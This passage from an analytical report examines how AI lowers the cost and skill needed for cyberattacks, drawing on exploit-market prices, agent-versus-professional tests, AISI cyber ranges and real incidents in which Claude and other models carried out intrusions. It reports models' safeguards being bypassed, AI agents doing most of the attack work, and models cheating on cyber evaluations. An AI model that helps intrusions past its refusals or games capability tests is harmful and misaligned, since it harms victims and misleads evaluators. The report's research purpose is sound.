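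The comparison with Zerodium also fails because the OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a computer, while Zerodium wanted a reliable way to take over a phone without its owner noticing. Anthropic's figures for exploits are more relevant. It reported that the same model turned known Linux flaws into working exploits within a day, for less than $2,000 each. The model did not have to find those flaws, but it did develop the exploits, which took a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's study.

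Costs have kept falling since then. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, tried generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that at first, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. In July, a model found it for $43, and in September, another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint knew the code had a flaw, whereas an attacker would also pay to search code that had none. But because Xint tested the models on the same flaw, the fall in cost between July and September is more informative than either price alone.

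These figures all cover computing alone and exclude the cost of people to set up the search, check the results and carry out the attack. How much of that work AI can also do is a separate question. But cheaper development already weakens one advantage of large organisations, which is their ability to spread the cost over many victims. An attacker who spends $100,000 developing an exploit needs many victims or a very rich one, while an attacker with a single modest target can afford to spend $5,000.

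### Have broker prices responded?

There is little sign so far that AI has lowered exploit prices. Crowdfense's top offers for phone exploits were the same in 2026 as in 2024. In May 2026, sellers on criminal forums asked $105,000 for an exploit against the website software WordPress and $200,000 for one against Microsoft's Exchange email server, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). Kaspersky's earlier analysis of just over twenty listings found an average price of about $100,000 for exploits that let an attacker run code remotely.

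Unchanged advertised prices are weak evidence that market prices haven't changed. Brokers may leave old price lists on their websites, as Operation Zero's chief executive said of his competitors in 2023, and forum sellers can ask any price.

Prices may also stay high for good reasons. The flaw in Xint's test would be only one part of a full attack on Chrome, and a broker's customer wants the complete exploit chain, tested and kept secret. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that better tools make some flaws common while buyers pay more for whatever stays scarce. AISLE sells security tools and has an interest in this argument, but the argument would explain how finding a flaw could cost a few dollars while a phone exploit chain still costs millions.

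AI could instead make some exploits less valuable by shortening their lives. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, D'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search constantly, so the buyer has to assume that someone else will find it soon. She expects the market for half-days to swing quickly between surplus and shortage.

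A cheap exploit with a short life may not save an attacker much. If the gang's $100,000 gateway exploit lasts long enough for only five victims instead of 200, each break-in costs $20,000 instead of $500. The exploit's price would have to fall to $2,500 to bring the cost per break-in back to $500. But defenders benefit from faster discovery only if they install the updates. If a company leaves its gateway unpatched for months, an attacker has plenty of time to use even a half-day.

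The scanner company can learn more from testing its own gateway than from a broker's price list. Schechter suggested gradually raising a reward until someone reported a flaw. The company could do much the same with AI, spending a little more on each search until one succeeds. If it has spent $3,000, including on failed searches, by the time it finds a usable flaw, an attacker with the same tools and enough skill to use them could probably find one for about that much. If it finds nothing, that result holds only until the next model comes out.

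## How much attack work AI can replace

An attacker who has found or bought a usable flaw still has to use it to get into the network, recover when something goes wrong, find the valuable files and copy them. This can take a skilled person days or weeks. Researchers have tested how much of this work AI can do by giving people and AI systems the same tasks and by building practice networks for AI to attack. They use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases what an attacker can do or how often they can do it.

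### AI agents against professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues tested AI agents against ten security professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent is an AI model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They scored each finding on how hard the flaw was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do.

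They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
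| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals when it used several models and five when it used only GPT-5. GPT-5 beat two professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none when it ran in CyAgent, a research tool. An attacker who only subscribes to a model may therefore get much less out of it than a research team does, but Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS for anyone to use. Two other agents refused the task, while ARTEMIS ran the same underlying models without a refusal.

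Computing cost $18.21 an hour for the GPT-5 version and $59 for the version that used several models. The average American penetration tester earns about $60 an hour. The comparison is incomplete because the wage excludes an employer's other costs and the computing figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched every run.

ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the professionals and struggled with programs that require clicking through windows. It also tended to report a flaw and move on. On one system it reported minor problems and missed a serious one that eight of the ten professionals found. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests its difficulty was noticing them. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they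 would normally have blocked.

### Novices with AI help

An agent that performs like a professional weakens the link between actor and capability only if non-professionals can use it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at RAND with 157 people, some novices and some with technical experience. Only half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026.

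AI made little measurable difference to participants' performance. On the easiest exercise, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions, so AI may have mainly helped them get started. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

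The same group then gave the exercises to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every one in under an hour. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

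The second experiment used newer models and had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues did not separate the effects of these two changes, and they did not recruit novices for the second test, but a novice could have written their instructions. An agent that writes attack tools on request removes much of the difference between the Defense Science Board's bottom two tiers. A trial that measures how well a novice follows a chatbot's advice can badly underestimate what the novice can get an agent to do.

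### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out an entire attack on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". The model starts with some access and has to complete a sequence of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

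In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

These ranges had no defenders watching the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether AI can plan and carry out a long attack, but very little about whether it can do so unnoticed. AISI has since built harder ranges with stronger security measures, and it reports that Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5 did not complete the hardest one.

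Models have also improved at attacking real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 percent of Easy challenges, 30 percent of Medium ones and 39 percent of Hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, the top category. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for AI.

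### How long a task AI can finish

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. At 80 percent reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for security tasks were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its tasks can no longer measure the model's limit.

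A separate estimate by Lyptus Research uses 50 percent reliability. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lower reliability may be the relevant one for an attacker who can search a copy of a product at home and try again after each failure, whereas an intruder in a live network may get only one chance.

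These horizons are rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also caps how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) each attempt can use, and it says the cap makes its results understate what models can do. The results could also be too high, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and if evaluators miss it, a model gets credit for skill it did not use.

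### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Attackers in the Defense Science Board's middle tiers depend on discovering flaws, but AI's clearest recent gain is in exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

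Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was much less sure about the discovery of flaws. After Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software, serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in computing credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, heavily checked software that developers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

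Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. That still matters to an attacker without expertise, who can't easily tell a real flaw from a plausible false alarm. If the model also turns the flaw into a working exploit, the attacker can see that the flaw is real.

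### When a capability leaves its developer's control

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how people use their models, refuse requests and close accounts. These controls stop working when someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, because anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months for two other models, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in 2026 across all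 kinds of tasks, so hacking ability may spread a little more slowly than general ability.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. If it lagged closed models by six to seven months, it would match those from around the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. These researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI found much the same ability. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing.

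By November, the gap to Mythos had closed further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5, from June, on three of the new ranges. Epoch AI rates Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anyone could therefore download a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release.

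Someone writing a security requirement should therefore assume that a developer's access controls delay attackers' access to a capability by about half a year. If the scanner company buys a gateway to use for five years, it can't leave an attack capability out of its requirement just because only a few approved organisations have it today.

### Finding the expensive stages

Good results on separate tasks do not show how much AI reduces the resources an attack needs, because AI may be best at the parts that need few. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a framework in 2025 to address this problem, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) summarise in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The DeepMind researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative kinds of attack, and divided each into stages. Experts then identified the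 "bottlenecks", meaning stages that take at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. The last step is to measure how much AI reduces the resources those bottlenecks need.

The invented figures below are for an attack on the scanner company that would cost $100,000 without AI.

| Stage | Cost without AI | Bottleneck? | Total cost if AI makes only this stage ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
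| Researching the company | $8,000 | No | $92,800 |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | $60,000 | Yes | $46,000 |
| Moving through the network | $25,000 | Yes | $77,500 |
| Copying out the designs | $7,000 | No | $93,700 |

AI that is excellent at exploits would more than halve the cost of this attack, while AI that is equally good at research would hardly change it. Even if exploits became free, the thieves would still need $40,000 for everything else, and moving through the network would become their largest expense.

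However, cost is a poor measure of a stage's difficulty when money cannot buy what the stage requires. If the thieves need an employee's cooperation and cannot get it, that stage blocks the attack, however little of the budget it takes up. The framework works best for attacks that people can already carry out and that AI might make cheaper.

### Estimating uplift by operational capacity level

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate uplift with RAND's operational capacity levels, which run from amateur attempts at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at OC5. They model nine scenarios, including phishing at OC1, data theft at OC2, ransomware at OC3, sabotage of infrastructure at OC4 and espionage at OC5. In each one, the expected harm in a year is the product of four factors:

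expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divide the attack into its essential steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiply these probabilities. They estimate every factor first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability, as measured by two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

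Little direct evidence connects a benchmark score with the number of phishing gangs, so the second set of estimates comes from expert judgement. For each factor, nine security experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. They completed only one scenario, OC3 ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

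For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The humans also expected a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

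Murray and colleagues define "volume uplift" as the growth in the total number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

If AI doubled the number of attackers from 1,000 to 2,000 and raised each one's attempts from 10 a year to 15, attacks would rise from 10,000 a year to 30,000, a volume uplift of 3.

The largest volume uplifts were for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft, both with the best AI of October 2025 and with an imagined AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. OC1 phishing also had the largest increase in total harm with the 2025 models. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Total harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but uplift did not consistently rise or fall with the attacker's level.

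For OC5 espionage, all four factors and the total number of attacks fell with the 2025 models. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools of that time would hinder highly skilled teams and sometimes mislead them. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

The second reason is that, as a side effect of the method, a narrower range can greatly lower an estimate's average even when the most likely value stays the same. For quantities, the models use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the original estimate ranged from 1 to 30, with 2 most likely. Its average is 6.5. If a simulated expert keeps 2 as the most likely value but gives a range from 1 to 4, the average falls to about 2.2. The result for OC5 is therefore poor evidence that AI makes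 states less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The October 2025 models are also out of date. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview has essentially reached the top of Cybench, so the estimates for an AI that solves every task are now closer to current conditions.

The method is also limited as a test of whether attacker labels still work. RAND's levels describe operations, but Murray and colleagues apply them to people, defining an OC3 attacker as one who would carry out operations up to OC3. They also left out scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. In their models, an amateur who uses AI can therefore launch more or better OC1 attacks but never becomes an OC3 attacker. They did compare small and large targets at the same attacker level. For ransomware, they found no clear sign that AI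 let attackers move up to larger companies, and for infrastructure the evidence was mixed.

### What small budgets buy

Converting budgets into labour can give a rough idea of movement between levels. RAND describes an OC1 operation as comparable to one person working for several days with up to $1,000, and an OC2 operation as comparable to one skilled person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. The conversion below assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on computing at ordinary prices.

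The first two rows also assume that an hour of ARTEMIS is worth an hour of a professional's time. This is reasonable for the version with several models, which outscored nine of ten professionals over ten hours, and somewhat generous for the GPT-5 version, which ranked in the middle. The third row uses AISI's 20-hour range. It combines Mythos Preview's success rate of six in ten with the price of a full run on Claude Opus 4.6, about $85, assuming that Mythos Preview's performance becomes available at the Opus 4.6 price. Each completed attack then costs $85 ÷ 0.6, or about $142, which is $7.08 per hour of expert work.

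| Basis | Cost of one human-equivalent hour | OC1 budget buys | OC2 budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | 17 hours | 170 hours |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | 55 hours | 550 hours |
| AISI's range, with assumed price | $7.08 | 141 hours | 1,410 hours |

If the AI costs $59 an hour, the attacker could hire a person for about the same money, though an honest penetration tester would refuse the job. At $7.08 an hour, the OC1 budget buys three and a half weeks of full-time expert work, which is within the range RAND associates with OC2. The OC2 budget buys about 35 weeks.

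RAND's OC3 operations are comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. If "several" means three, that is about 4,800 hours. At $7.08 an hour, the OC2 budget would buy less than a third of those hours. Counting hours alone, an attacker could buy all of an OC3 team's labour for about $34,000, a small fraction of the OC3 budget.

### Why hours do not add up to a team

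The 141 hours in the table are the total for seven separate attacks of about 20 hours each. A single attack that needs 141 hours is much harder, because the attacker has to remember what worked, notice when an early assumption was wrong and keep hundreds of decisions consistent. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

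Small chances of failure also add up. If an attack has ten stages and a model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, it completes the attack only 11 percent of the time. Allowing one retry at each stage would raise that to 66 percent, as long as the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and nobody notices the failure. Retries on a practice range only use more computing, but a failed attempt on a defended network may alert the people who can shut the attacker out.

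Running more copies of a model may help less than hiring more people, because the copies may all miss the same flaws. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found 49 different flaws between them. Most of the ten found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. Using several different models should help. ARTEMIS did much better with several models than with GPT-5 alone, though Lin and colleagues attribute that mainly to the strength of the models.

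Software can also coordinate attack work. ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once under its supervisor, so it could follow several leads in parallel, whereas one human tester noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress another model had made on the same target. A group of agents may eventually do the work of a ten-person hacking team, but evaluators would have to demonstrate this in a long attack against active defenders.

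Some members of a human team do work that none of these tests measured, such as paying an accomplice, judging which stolen document a buyer wants, or deciding to stay quiet for a month. An attack may also have to wait for an employee to return from leave or an administrator to log in, and more computing does not shorten the wait. A requirement that describes an attacker by headcount would now be more useful if it also stated the longest attack the attacker can complete against a defended system.

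## Attackers who used AI to exceed their own skill

Tests on practice networks do not show whether real criminals get the same help from AI. To learn this from an actual intrusion, an investigator has to know both what the AI did and what the attacker could have done alone. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, broke into Nvidia and Microsoft, largely by using stolen passwords and deceiving employees, before AI agents could do such work. If a similar group used AI to break into the same companies today, the break-ins alone would not show that the group needed AI to succeed.

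### Six hundred firewalls

The best evidence of an attacker's unaided skill comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group looking for money, and knows of no link to a state.

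The investigators found the attacker's plans, notes, source code and victims' data on a server that anyone could open. They rated the attacker's skill without AI as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine jobs, but couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an attack had failed, or improvise when a network differed from the plan.

At least two commercial AI services supplied much of the skill the attacker lacked, writing step-by-step plans with time estimates and programs in several languages for finding devices, sorting stolen settings and mapping victims' networks. AWS notes that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. Once, the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines.

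In several organisations, the attacker moved from the firewall to the central directory of user accounts and copied all its login data. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

But the attacker got into the firewalls only by trying common passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet without a second login step. Attempts to exploit known software flaws inside the networks mostly failed, because the owners had installed the fixes or the flaws did not apply. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its main systems as "well-protected". The attacker generally moved on from such networks to easier ones. AI had let a mediocre attacker try a great many targets, but it did little to help against the well-defended ones.

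### Government records in Mexico

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal data from nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports the findings of Gambit Security, the company that uncovered the theft. Gambit counted 195 million identity and tax records, which is more than Mexico's population, so some presumably belong to companies or dead people, or are duplicates. The attackers sent the AI systems more than 1,000 requests, which led to over 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and ran about three quarters of the remote activity. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, which the attackers fed back to Claude.

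The attacker's own skill is much less clear than in the FortiGate case. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and accounts differ on how many people took part. Live Science describes a small group. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes "a single capable operator" who directed every stage. If that is right, the case mainly shows a competent person doing the work of several.

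There is better evidence about one skill, knowledge of industrial control systems. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine an intrusion into a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and had not set out to attack one. The intruder told Claude to explore the office network. Claude identified one server as a possible route to the utility's controls, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the controls.

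In Li and colleagues' scale of attackers for nuclear plants, knowledge of industrial equipment separates the second level from the lowest. Claude supplied some of that knowledge without being asked, but recognising a control server is far from enough to make a water system malfunction.

Claude also refused some requests and asked for proof that the work was authorised, but the attackers needed only 40 minutes to get past its safeguards. In related intrusions in April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers repeatedly fail to copy a password database and then succeed, probably with scripts that AI had written for them. The same attackers had left their AI chat interface open to the internet without noticing, and AI did not help them fix that mistake.

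Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention. It had announced $61 million in funding the week before it went public with the case, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. But the main facts do not rest on Gambit alone, because Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of the recovered files.

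### Extortion, ransomware and false employees

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways in, helped during the break-ins, decided which data to take and studied victims' finances to set the ransom. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

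The extortionist was probably skilled already, because they had given Claude a file of preferred methods and priorities to work from. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, used the case to illustrate how one sophisticated person could now do what had once taken a team of them, in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

A ransomware seller in Britain is a better example of someone exceeding their own skill. The seller offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and related tools on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic found the software capable, with features for avoiding detection, but the seller did not appear able to write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude. This judgement is a little uncertain, because a person who hands everything to an AI may have skills they don't show.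 Anthropic also names no victims. The case is good evidence that an unskilled person can make an advanced tool with AI, but it doesn't show that the seller could have broken into a company and used it.

Anthropic also found unskilled people working for a state. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for its weapons programmes. It used to train these workers for years at leading universities. The ones Anthropic observed held engineering jobs but seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. A defender who knew only that they worked for a "nation-state" would have badly overestimated what each could do alone.

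### A capable group saving labour

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the attempts succeeded. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

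If those percentages measure labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But there is no sign that the group lacked the skill to do the work by hand, and a state could have hired more people. The campaign matters to weaker attackers mainly as a method to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company has since seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software now reproduces much of it.

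### Sixteen techniques or twenty

Individual cases cannot show how common it is for attackers to use AI to exceed their own skill. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

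Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, but then a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplying would give a score of zero, but adding still flags the case. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

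The share of users who scored medium or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues found that the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. They write that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. The risk score correlated only weakly with the number of techniques (0.27) and with the user's technical skill (0.28, after removing skill from the score). Squaring those correlations shows that each factor accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in the score.

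Analysts have long judged attackers' skill by the traces they leave, which works only if weak attackers seldom leave the same traces as strong ones. The invented figures below assume that one attacker in ten is skilled.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers who use at least 16 techniques | 80% | 80% |
| Other attackers who use at least 16 techniques | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that an attacker who uses at least 16 is skilled | 47% | 13% |

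Skilled attackers behave the same way in both columns. But in the second, the analyst learns almost nothing from seeing 16 techniques, because the chance that the attacker is skilled is then 13 percent, barely above the 10 percent the analyst would have guessed beforehand. Anyone who inferred a professional team from the FortiGate attacker's toolkit, as the Defense Science Board did from Flame, would have been wrong.

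Guru and colleagues counted only the techniques for which people used Claude. A skilled attacker may use many others without help, so the real gap in ability could be much wider than four techniques. The study shows that the number of techniques is a poor guide to skill among Claude users who got caught. It had no comparison group of attackers working without AI, so it can't show how much better a guide that number used to be.

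How people used Claude was more informative. Most users (560) had it help write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of this difference arises because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities. The Chinese state-sponsored group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because it had linked the steps so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack alone, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

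### Refinement or new ability

CSIS argues that AI has made existing attacks faster and cheaper without changing what those attacks are. It says states such as Russia and China have only improved abilities they already had. The least skilled attackers get faulty code from criminal AI tools and often can't find the errors. Two ransomware programs shared the same encryption flaws because both used code from the same AI tool. CSIS therefore expects moderately skilled groups to gain most, since they know enough to check the AI's work but have lacked the staff to operate at scale. Writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, CSIS judged that AI was not yet producing zero-days at scale and that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational".

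Newer cases support the point about familiar attacks. In September Anthropic described the attacks it had stopped as mostly involving stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other well-known methods. The point about the middle also holds up fairly well. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group that used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group took thousands of them in less than six hours and that the system fixed its own faults without an operator.

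SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* compares the scale of such attacks to that of attacks by larger, better-resourced groups. But the criminals, known as TeamPCP, were hardly beginners, as they had been compromising major distribution sites for open-source software since March.

CSIS's judgement about zero-days has held up less well. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal who had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The criminal had planned to use it on many victims, and Google may have prevented the attacks by finding the exploit first, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

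In Anthropic's September cases, attackers went further and used Claude to find or exploit undocumented flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws around the clock, found several unknown ones in a major security product, and confirmed them in its own laboratory. One search of network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Separately, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics.

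It is harder to say how far these people exceeded their own skill. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group also collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, so it may have had official support. Anthropic presents the activist as an example of AI turning "low-level" hackers into advanced ones, but offers no separate evidence of what the activist could do without Claude. These cases show that very small groups can now find and use zero-days, but not that novices can.

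Attacks also run with less human supervision than CSIS described. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, extracted login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found and decided how to make money from it.

Anthropic concludes that intent, and no longer sophistication, is the main difference between state and non-state attackers. Its cases can't support that conclusion, because Anthropic says it chose them for being notable and doesn't consider them typical. The investigators also sell AI or security products, and they see only the attackers they catch. Attackers who tried AI and gave up rarely become case studies, which makes AI look more helpful than it is. Careful attackers, and those running open-weight models on their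 own computers, may never be caught, which hides some of AI's effect. None of the hacking cases in the September report involved a Mythos-class model, so they provide little evidence of what attackers can do now that comparable models are free to download.

### How far up the scale the cases go

The Defense Science Board's tiers make it possible to separate the steps that attackers have taken with AI from those they have not.

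| Step | Best cases | Strength of the evidence |
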